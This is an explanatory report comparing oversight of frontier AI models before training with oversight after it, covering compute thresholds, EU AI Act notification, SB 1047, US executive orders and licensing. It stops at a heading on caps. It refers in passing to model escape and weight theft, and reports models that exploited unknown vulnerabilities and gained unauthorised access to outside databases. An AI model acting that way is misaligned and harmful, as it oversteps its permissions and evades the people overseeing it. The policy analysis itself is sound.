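# Overseeing frontier AI models before training or after: compute-stage and deployment-stage oversight compared

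## The stages of a frontier model and the meaning of "before" and "after"

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Building one takes an enormous amount of computation, which a company must plan and pay for in advance. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

Governments and AI companies can try at two stages to keep a frontier model from doing harm. Compute-stage oversight consists of duties, conditions or limits that apply before the training run starts, when the planned computing power is nearly all there is to inspect. Deployment-stage oversight consists of tests, conditions or powers that apply to a trained model, before or after its release. The words "before" and "after" can be ambiguous because a model goes through several stages and people measure from different ones.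 It helps to follow a single model from start to finish.

### The plan and the chips

Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Their trained values are called weights. The company will use 30 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. Before training can start, it has to reserve chips in its own data centres or a cloud provider's.

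At this point there is no model to control, only a plan, a budget and booked computing time. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers carefully estimate the size of a run in advance because it is so expensive, and that a cloud provider can check how much computation a customer uses without seeing the model's design or its data. The provider therefore learns the scale of the project but very little about its purpose. If the company cancels at this stage, it loses money and time but leaves no model weights behind.

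The scale itself is simple to work out. Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. For a standard language model the estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the 6. Running a token forward through the model costs about 2 operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that. For the planned model, 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) comes to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

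Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the run actually achieves. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, at 989 trillion operations a second. At roughly 40% use, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A hundred thousand of them perform 4 × 10^19 a second, so 9 × 10^25 operations take 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days.

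These are estimates, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its 17 trillion training tokens give 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would overestimate the compute about thirtyfold.

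### Training and testing

Pre-training is the first long training run, on large amounts of varied data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. During the run, the company saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, so from this stage on there is something to copy or steal. The company controls the checkpoints. A cloud provider may be able to see that a very large job is running, but nobody else needs to know about it. The company can still stop the run and delete the weights, and no model will remain as long as no copy has left its control.

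Post-training comes next, and it shapes how the model reasons and behaves. The developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on selected examples, and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into three parts: generating the answers, scoring them with a reference model, and updating the weights. For each generated token, the first two parts each take a forward pass, at about 2 operations per parameter, and the third takes the usual 6, for a total of about 10. If the company trains its model on 2 trillion tokens of the model's own answers, this adds 10^25 FLOP, a ninth of what pre-training took.

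Whether that extra ninth should count is disputed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. That reason is weaker now, because the International AI Safety Report finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The European Commission tells developers to generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, but lets them leave out exploratory experiments and testing.

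The company then runs capability evaluations, which test what a trained or partly trained model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. Many developers pair these with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Outsiders know only what the company chooses or is legally required to share. At this stage, the company can still restrict access to the weights, retrain the model or delete it.

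A test result describes a model as it was when tested, with the tools the testers gave it. Developers and users keep adding software around the model that lets it plan, search and act, which makes it more capable without further training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses "non-model gains" to mean improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training, and points out that they cost far less than a pre-training run.

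### Use and release

A model's first users are often the staff of the company that made it. This use inside the company is called internal deployment, and the public may get access only later, or never. Outsiders know least about this stage. When a company releases a model, users and journalists soon notice its faults. Internal use produces no such signals, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, and most legal duties apply only once the model is released externally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes governance of this stage as apparently absent. The company can switch the model off at any time, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done, such as writing code that now runs in other systems.

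With hosted access, customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Anyone with an account can probe the model's behaviour, so public knowledge of it grows quickly. The developer can still add filters, block users or withdraw the model, but it can't retrieve the outputs customers have already received. Some customers may use those outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Withdrawing the original model doesn't affect models already trained this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who used distillation to fine-tune highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples.

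The last possible step is open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights. Everyone who downloads them controls a copy that nobody can recall, and safeguards are easier to remove. Outsiders can study the model as closely as they like, though the weights reveal little about the training data.

In real projects, the stages overlap and repeat, and different companies may carry out different ones. Many models never go beyond hosted access. Even so, outsiders can usually learn the size of a project long before they can learn what the model does, and each step towards wider use usually leaves less that anyone can undo.

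### Before what, and after what

Economists and lawyers classify rules as *ex ante* (beforehand) or *ex post* (afterwards) relative to an event, which has to be specified. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) takes harm as that event. Ex ante policies, such as safety standards, act on a risky activity before it causes harm, and ex post policies, such as the threat of a lawsuit, apply after it does. One of the paper's examples is the testing a manufacturer must do before the US Food and Drug Administration licenses a drug, which counts as ex ante even though the drug already exists.

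The distinction rarely matters for drugs, but it matters a great deal for AI models because a model still in the laboratory could copy itself onto someone else's computer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives three examples of ex ante measures for frontier AI: obtaining a licence, submitting a safety case and buying insurance. A regulator could require a licence before training begins, whereas a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use, will usually rely on tests of a finished system. Both come before the harm, but the weights may already exist by the time the safety case is submitted. Other writers define "before" relative to deployment and use the term "pre-deployment" measures, so a test of finished weights also counts as "before".

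The same measure changes sides as the reference event changes:

| Measure | Relative to the start of training | Relative to release | Relative to harm from the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin a large run | before | before | before |
| Capability evaluation of the finished model | after | before | before |
| Withdrawal of hosted access on signs of misuse | after | after | before or after |
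| Lawsuit for damages | after | after | after |

The second row causes the most confusion. A developer who tests a model a week before launch does so before any customer can misuse it. But the model could be stolen or misused internally throughout the testing, and either could cause harm before release.

Here, "early" means before a training run starts, and "late" means once a trained model exists, whether or not anyone outside the company has access to it. A pre-release test therefore counts as late. "During training" refers to the weeks in between.

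### Trigger, evidence and action

Any rule has three parts, which can fall at quite different stages: a trigger that brings a duty into force, evidence on which someone bases a decision, and the action that results.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal or voluntary duty applies. The report calls the moment at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate compute before training, but test results are available only after development, and the effect on society can be measured only after deployment. This limits what rules can require in practice, because if a developer discovers after deployment that a rule covers its model, it is too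 late to require particular care with the training data.

Two rules can have the same trigger, such as a planned run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but require decisions at different times. Under the first, the company needs permission before it begins training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a regime of this kind, in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Under the second, the company notifies the regulator, trains the model, and tests it, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. The planned model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger both rules. Under the first it might never exist, while under the second it will exist by the end of the month, before its safeguards have been decided.

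Heim and Koessler favour the second use. They want to use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds to determine most of the safeguards. The exceptions are a few precautions during the training run, such as strong security for the weights. The EU's rules work similarly. The European Commission expects a developer to estimate its compute before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate crosses the legal threshold, to notify the Commission within two weeks. The notification doesn't by itself stop anything. A developer that thinks the threshold wrongly covers its model may object and support the objection with forecasts of the model's scores, so some evidence about capabilities can also come early, though only as a prediction.

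*Beyond Training* (2026) calls this the "threshold-as-trigger" pattern and faults it for missing models that become highly capable in ways the compute count leaves out, such as heavy computation at the time of use. That criticism is fair, and it applies whether the threshold is used as a filter or a ban. But if the threshold selects a harmless model, a filter only subjects it to a round of testing, while a ban blocks it entirely. Critics of compute thresholds often overlook this difference.

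A trigger can also come from one model and lead to action on another. If a test of this year's model reveals a dangerous skill, a regulator might attach conditions to next year's training run. The evidence then arrives after the first model has been trained but before the second has.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the company pauses its 26-day run after 13 days and tests the checkpoint. It has used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP and has weights that work to some degree, so the test gives real evidence of ability, which no early measure can. The finished model doesn't exist yet, and the company can still decide not to use the other half of the compute. The European Commission treats the checkpoint and the final version as the same model, because it counts everything from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as one model. That makes sense for duties that run continuously, but it obscures whether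 a test came before or after dangerous weights existed. The test came too late to prevent them if the checkpoint is already dangerous, but it may have come in time if the danger would have appeared only in the last week. Such a check belongs with the measures that act during training, between the early and late ones.

Oversight is harder to classify as early or late when a company post-trains an old model again. Suppose the company plans to put its model through a much longer course of reinforcement learning a year after release. By the Commission's reading, this would still be the same model because the same provider is doing the work, and the new compute would be added to the old. Oversight of the original weights is late because they already exist, but a limit on the new run would be early because it hasn't started. "Early" should therefore refer to a particular run rather than to a model's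 name, and test results from before the new run don't establish what the model can do after it.

In the third case, the developer has published the model's weights and another company fine-tunes them. Any oversight of the published model now comes late, and its developer has no say in what happens next. The fine-tuning run could still be overseen before it starts, but there may be nobody in a position to see it coming. By the formula above, fine-tuning the 500-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which 200 of the same chips could finish in about ten hours. Unlike an order for 100,000 chips, an order for 200 is not conspicuous.

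Rules for this case must specify when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. The European Commission's indicative threshold is met when the modification uses a third of the original model's training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed amount of compute instead. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have become a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the European threshold is 10^26 FLOP, more than three times California's.

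In 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach its threshold, but one apparently did the next spring. Cursor, which makes coding software, launched a model named Composer 2 in March 2026. The Chinese developer Moonshot confirmed, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, that Composer 2 was built on its open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only a quarter of the total compute, according to TBPN Digest's *Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2 with RL fine-tuning* (2026). If so, Cursor used three times as much compute on the modification as Moonshot had used on the original, which is nine times the Commission's threshold. A rule about training could sensibly treat a run that large relative to its base, unlike the ten-hour run, as a new project with a "before" of its own. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that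 Cursor built the successor, Composer 2.5, from the same published weights.

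## The argument for acting early and the argument for acting late

If "early" means before a particular training run starts, the case for each stage comes down to a short list of premises. The case for acting early has four:

1. Outsiders can see a large training run coming and can stop it.
2. Training compute predicts danger well enough to pick out the runs that matter.
3. A dangerous model can do harm as soon as it exists.
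4. Some losses of control over a model are irreversible.

If all four are true, the start of the run is the last point at which anyone can be sure of preventing the harm.

The case for acting late has three:

1. Testers can measure how dangerous a finished model is.
2. The developer keeps control of the model until someone has decided what to do with it.
3. Acting earlier would block many harmless models.

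If these claims are true, waiting does little harm and leads to a better decision, because the decision-maker can examine the model itself instead of relying on a forecast.

The two lists contradict each other less than they seem to. Compute could predict danger well enough even if a ban based on it would block many harmless models. Suppose twenty planned training runs exceed a compute threshold. One of them would produce a dangerous model, and no run below the threshold would. The threshold catches every dangerous model, but a ban would also stop nineteen harmless ones. Whether compute counts as a good predictor here depends on whether one minds missing a dangerous model more than blocking harmless ones.

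The two arguments conflict more sharply over the time between the end of training and the decision. Harm can already happen then, so the argument for acting late requires "control" in a strong sense, meaning that nobody steals the weights and the company's own use of the model does no serious harm. An irreversible mistake is a much stronger reason to act before the facts are known than one that someone can later undo.

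### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Older technologies posed the same problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*).

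Collingridge uses the example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. Now the effects are obvious, but change is difficult. Collingridge argues that technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: by the time people know which controls they want, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed around it and obstruct those controls.

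People learned the car's effects through use, which also made the car hard to change, so they lost control as they gained knowledge. But testers can study an AI model before any customer depends on it. If the tests are good and the weights are secure, the developer or a regulator has both knowledge and control for a period after training, so ignorance before training need not give way directly to loss of control after it. The argument for acting late depends on that period existing. But control over a model can disappear much faster than control over cars did, because one theft of the weights is enough, even if the model has no users.

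Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly, and that discovering and undoing it both cost little. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists related advice from the same book, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. This seems to favour acting early, since a company can do a postponed training run later but cannot recall published weights.

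Croy doubts that the advice is usable as it stands. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of how common and how severe the mistakes will be. If people were as ignorant as Collingridge supposed, they would have no reason to prefer one path to another. Croy answers this problem by arguing that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

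A new frontier model is more like the electric car, because its developers have earlier models to compare it with. Genus and Stirling similarly argue that people may get the knowledge they need to avoid big mistakes from a class of comparable decisions, even when they know little about how the technology will work in practice. The premise that compute predicts danger depends on the empirical question of how much people can learn about a much larger model from last year's models.

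### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell names four factors for deciding when society should control a risk through safety rules and when through lawsuits: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

A companion model shows how the first three work. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company spends an amount x on precautions, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best spending for society minimises

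x + p(x)h

A company that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

Here q is the chance that someone sues after an accident, and y is the value of the company's assets, which is the most it can pay.

Some invented figures illustrate the gap. Suppose an accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the company has $100 billion, and the chance of a lawsuit is one half. Without precautions the chance of an accident is 10%, and spending x billion dollars on them divides that chance by 1 + x. Society would be best off if the company spent $9 billion, which would reduce the chance to 1%. But the company expects an accident to cost it only $50 billion, half of what it has, so it spends about $1.2 billion, which leaves the chance at about 4.5%.

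Regulation has a different weakness in this model: the regulator can't tell which companies are riskier, so it sets one standard for all of them based on the average risk. Suppose nine companies in ten could do only $10 billion of harm and the tenth could do $1 trillion. With the same figures for accidents, the best single standard would require about $2.3 billion of precautions, which is more than the nine should spend and far less than the tenth should. Shavell finds that using both tools is usually best, because the threat of a lawsuit leads the riskier companies to take more precautions than the standard requires. If that threat is weak enough, though, liability adds nothing to regulation.

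Sarel applied the four factors to ChatGPT in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) and found that three tended to favour lawsuits, though one of the three did so only if AI companies had enough money to pay. Sarel's main example was a lawyer who relies on a wrong answer from ChatGPT and damages a client's case. The factors give a different result for a frontier developer whose model might contribute to a catastrophe.

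Sarel argues that AI companies know more than regulators about the available precautions and their cost, which favours lawsuits. That holds for frontier developers too, but before a training run starts, even the developer doesn't know exactly what it will produce. Shavell's basic model assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do. In an extension where companies may underestimate the harm, they take even less care. A government might also know things that no single developer does, for instance about attempts to steal weights from several companies.

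**Ability to pay.** Shavell points out that even a large firm can do more harm than its assets would cover. A rich developer could compensate the lawyer's client many times over, but probably not the victims of a pandemic. For the worst harms, this factor clearly favours regulation.

Injurers tend to escape lawsuits when the harm is spread thinly over many victims, takes years to appear, or can't be traced to its source. An attack that uses stolen weights, or a model distilled from another company's model, could be very hard to trace. The need to prove negligence is a further obstacle, and *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* counts it among the main shortcomings of current American law. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries that models cause. He also wants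 them to add a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which lets courts infer a defect from the way a product failed. Changes like these would raise q in Shavell's model but not y.

Regulation usually costs more to administer than lawsuits do, because it covers everyone, while lawsuits arise only after harm. Sarel adds that AI companies can move their servers abroad to avoid a country's rules. Cost is less of a problem for frontier models, because few companies can afford to train one and a regulator could concentrate on those, but these companies could still move abroad.

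Together, the factors favour regulation for catastrophic harm, while lawsuits remain useful for ordinary harm. An essay in Lawfare similarly concludes that regulation is probably the better choice if only one tool can be used for frontier AI, with lawsuits filling the gap until regulation arrives.

These arguments don't settle whether to act before or after training. Shavell, like Kolstad and colleagues, distinguishes acting before harm occurs from acting after it, and a training permit and a compulsory test of the finished model both come before harm. A developer's inability to pay for a catastrophe is a reason to have rules, but it supports both kinds equally.

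Knowledge is the factor that changes most once training ends. A regulator with test results has some idea of how much harm each model could do, so it no longer has to set one standard for every company. A ban above a compute threshold is closer to Shavell's uniform standard, which is too strict for some models and too lax for others. On this factor, the theory favours acting late, but only if the model does no harm before the regulator has the results.

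### The evidence dilemma

Rules can also produce knowledge, and a regulator may do some good just by gathering it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make mistakes, which makes lawsuits unpredictable and can discourage useful business. They argue that society can benefit from finding out in advance how risky firms are and basing safety standards on the findings.

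Much recent AI policy rests on a similar idea. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that governments may lock in policies that don't work if they act too soon, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they delay. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried about a technology becoming too entrenched to change, whereas the early danger here is that a bad rule becomes entrenched.

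The Carnegie report's answer is to write rules that produce evidence. Its model is SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had already presented as a blueprint for such rules in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first set out this approach under the name "trust but verify". Starting with the companies makes sense because they have much of the expertise, but their evidence is only as reliable as the government's checks. The Carnegie report calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

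Rules that produce evidence mostly leave the big decision about any particular training run until late. They can inform early action on later runs, but they can't prevent harm from the first model with a new dangerous ability if evidence of that ability arrives only once the model exists.

The main objection to acting late is that waiting for evidence is also a decision, and it has risks. Developers keep training models while the government learns. The hypothetical company with a 26-day run could complete fourteen such runs in a year on the same chips, and any of them might produce the first dangerous model. A government that waits for convincing evidence of a danger will act too late to prevent a disaster if that disaster is the first such evidence.

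The Carnegie report acknowledges the downside of delay and gives examples. In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A supporter of waiting could point out that governments now have evidence they lacked a year earlier and that the world has avoided catastrophe. A critic could reply that this evidence includes real intrusions and that future incidents may do more harm.

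The objection also applies to early action, because a government that forbids large training runs until the evidence improves is waiting too, and society goes without whatever the blocked models would have contributed. Croy, writing about technology in general, suggests that it may be reasonable to move ahead at the expense of flexibility in some cases, such as the search for a cure for AIDS. A ban also slows the gathering of evidence, because researchers can't test models that haven't been trained.

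### What would refute each premise

Each of the seven premises makes a factual claim, so evidence could count against it:

| Premise | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can see a large run coming and can stop it | Developers train frontier models unnoticed, or governments know about runs and have no means of stopping them |
| Compute predicts danger well enough | Many dangerous models come from runs too small for any workable threshold to cover |
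| A dangerous model can do harm as soon as it exists | Developers show that they can store and study such models with almost no risk of theft, escape or harmful internal use |
| Some losses of control are irreversible | Someone finds a reliable way to disable copies that other people hold |
| Testers can measure the danger of a finished model | Models pass good tests and then show the dangerous ability in use |
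| The developer keeps control until the decision | Theft, escape or harmful internal use happens between training and the decision |
| Acting earlier would block many harmless models | Most models trained above the proposed limit turn out to be dangerous |

Some of these claims are easier to test than others. One incident is enough to show that a model can do harm before release, though it is little evidence of how often that happens. A careful supporter of late oversight would say only that developers nearly always keep control of their models. A single theft wouldn't disprove that, so testing it takes a record of many models.

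The premise about harmless models is hard to test, because if a government blocks a training run, nobody finds out whether the model would have been harmless. The evidence has to come from models that developers trained when no such ban applied, and those may be a poor guide to larger ones. The premise is also an argument only against bans and delays, not against using a threshold as a filter.

Two of the premises also contain value judgements, in the words "well enough" and "many". In the example of the twenty runs, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to give up nineteen useful models to prevent one dangerous one.

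## Oversight before training

The first premise of the argument for acting early is that outsiders can see a large training run coming and can stop it. Four legal instruments build on this premise. The weakest requires a developer to announce the run, and a stronger one sets conditions that the developer must meet before starting. Licensing lets an authority refuse permission for a run, while a cap or ban prohibits in advance every run above a certain size.

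| Instrument | What the developer hands over | Who checks it | What the authority can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The planned compute and how the developer estimated it | A government office | Nothing |
| Conditions | A written safety plan | Government lawyers and auditors, mostly afterwards | Nothing in advance, though a court may halt a run that breaks the rules |
| Licence | An application with the plan and supporting evidence | A licensing agency, before the run | The run |
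| Cap or ban | Evidence that the run is under the limit | Inspectors | Every run over the limit |

### Notice of a planned run

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report "ongoing or planned" training, how they protected it from attackers, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

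The department set out the details in a proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Every quarter, a company would email the department if it planned to start a run above 10^26 FLOP within six months. The department would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Neither the order nor the proposed rule let the department refuse a run.

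Quarterly reporting did not guarantee that the government would hear about a training run before it ended. If the hypothetical company with the 26-day run decided on 20 April to start immediately, it would finish on 16 May, but its next notice wouldn't be due until 15 July. Such cases would probably be rare, because few companies would plan such a large run in a few days.

Whether the duty applies to the same company can also depend on how compute is counted. Its planned 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training falls just below the American threshold. But the proposed rule counted fine-tuning as training, and the company's reinforcement learning would add 10^25 FLOP. If the department added the two together, the total would be exactly 10^26, and any further training would trigger the duty.

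The department did collect information once, through a compulsory survey in January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order a year later, on his first day back in office. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and does not require licensing or clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The text quoted in Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) lets a company ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", but does not require the company to announce a training run.

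The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to things like public health or security, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission of such models. This duty can arise before training ends, and even before it begins, because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the run. Article 52 requires notice without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the developer meets the threshold or learns that it will.

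However, the notice period starts only when the developer knows the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, and no rule sets how long before training the notice must arrive. If the hypothetical company, whose run passes that threshold on its third day, makes its estimate the day before training, even a prompt notice may reach the Commission after the run has begun.

The notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes the method behind the estimate. A developer that disputes the classification has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid classification by promising good safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model and fine the developer. The notification procedure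 does not allow the Commission to forbid the training run.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, notification also brings duties of model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity, which apply from the moment a model meets the threshold. Some of them can therefore bind the developer during training. The duties apply only to companies that put a model on the EU market, though the Commission interprets that condition broadly enough to include some internal uses, such as a process essential to a service the company sells.

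The main change by late 2026 is that the Commission can enforce these duties with fines, a power it has had since 2 August. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that postponed other parts of the AI Act, left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

The industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" and regretted that the Omnibus proposal did not raise it (Euronews, 2025). The Commission can adjust it without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

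### Conditions to meet before the run

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity that took account of highly skilled and well-funded attackers, and the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control.

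Third, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The protocol also had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The developer would publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and send that version to California's Attorney General, who could ask for the rest.

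Much of the value of these early measures comes later. The argument for acting late depends on the developer keeping control of the model between the end of training and the decision about its use. Good security takes time to build, and a company that starts building it when training ends already has weights that can be stolen. The shutdown duty is weaker in this respect because it covers only copies that the developer controls, so a stolen copy would keep running.

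Nobody had to approve the protocol. A company that had met the conditions could start training the same day, and outside auditors would check its compliance every year from 2026. If the company broke the rules, the Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s would cost about $139 million, so the penalty for a first violation could reach about $14 million.

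Even that penalty applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. If a company had merely failed to build a shutdown mechanism, the Attorney General's main option was to ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. An injunction was also the bill's only real means of halting a training run.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to a threshold based on cost and computation, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

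The first objection concerns how well compute predicts danger. Meeting the second would require facts that don't exist before training, because nobody has used the model yet. The second objection is a good argument for also having rules about deployment, but a weak one against requiring secure computers and a shutdown mechanism beforehand. Those precautions make sense however the model is eventually used, and they cost little compared with a $100 million training run. Newsom himself agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

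### A licence for the run

Under a licensing law, a developer can't start training until a regulator agrees. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe the start of a large training run as a "go/no-go decision" in which a company accepts some level of risk on everyone's behalf. Licensing would move that decision from the company to the regulator, who would read much the same documents as under SB 1047, but before the run and with the power to block it.

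EU law already requires a permit of this kind for a different activity, testing certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. The company must submit a plan to a national authority and wait for approval. Under the amended Article 60, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law rules that out. The authorities can also carry out unannounced inspections.

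A similar deadline for training runs would limit how much a slow regulator could cost a company. But at $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would still waste $144 million, more than the hypothetical company's whole pre-training run costs. A sensible company would apply early and use the chips for something else while it waited.

Deciding what should count as a good reason to refuse is harder. Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable. Estimates of the risk from AI are still far too unreliable for such a rule, so Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on measured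 capabilities.

Before a training run, a model has no capabilities to measure. A regulator deciding on a licence can inspect the developer's security, shutdown mechanism and testing plan, but has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. A defensible licence might look a lot like SB 1047 with the checks done earlier.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, objects to pre-approval on broader grounds. In a discussion with a reader, he argued that requiring it above a compute threshold carries "a serious risk of creating a central planning agency", because rules about models inevitably turn into rules about their uses. This worry is serious because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and officials who decide whether it should exist will be tempted to decide which of those uses are worth having. Ball was willing to accept reporting duties as a temporary measure.

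The usual reply is that a high threshold affects only a few companies. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a threshold can single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies and academics.

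This reply addresses concerns about the burden of regulation better than concerns about the regulator's power. An agency with five licence-holders could still decide which models everyone else gets to build on. The number of companies covered may also grow. The same article reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest training run would be only a tenth the size of the largest run about a year and a half later. If nobody raised the threshold, many more models would reach it, and tens of models are approaching the EU's.

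Narrow grounds for refusal would better address Ball's objection. If the agency could refuse a run only because the weights were poorly protected or the shutdown mechanism didn't work, it would have little opportunity to plan the economy. But it also couldn't stop a well-secured run that it thought too dangerous, and some people want licences mainly to give it that power.

### A cap or a ban

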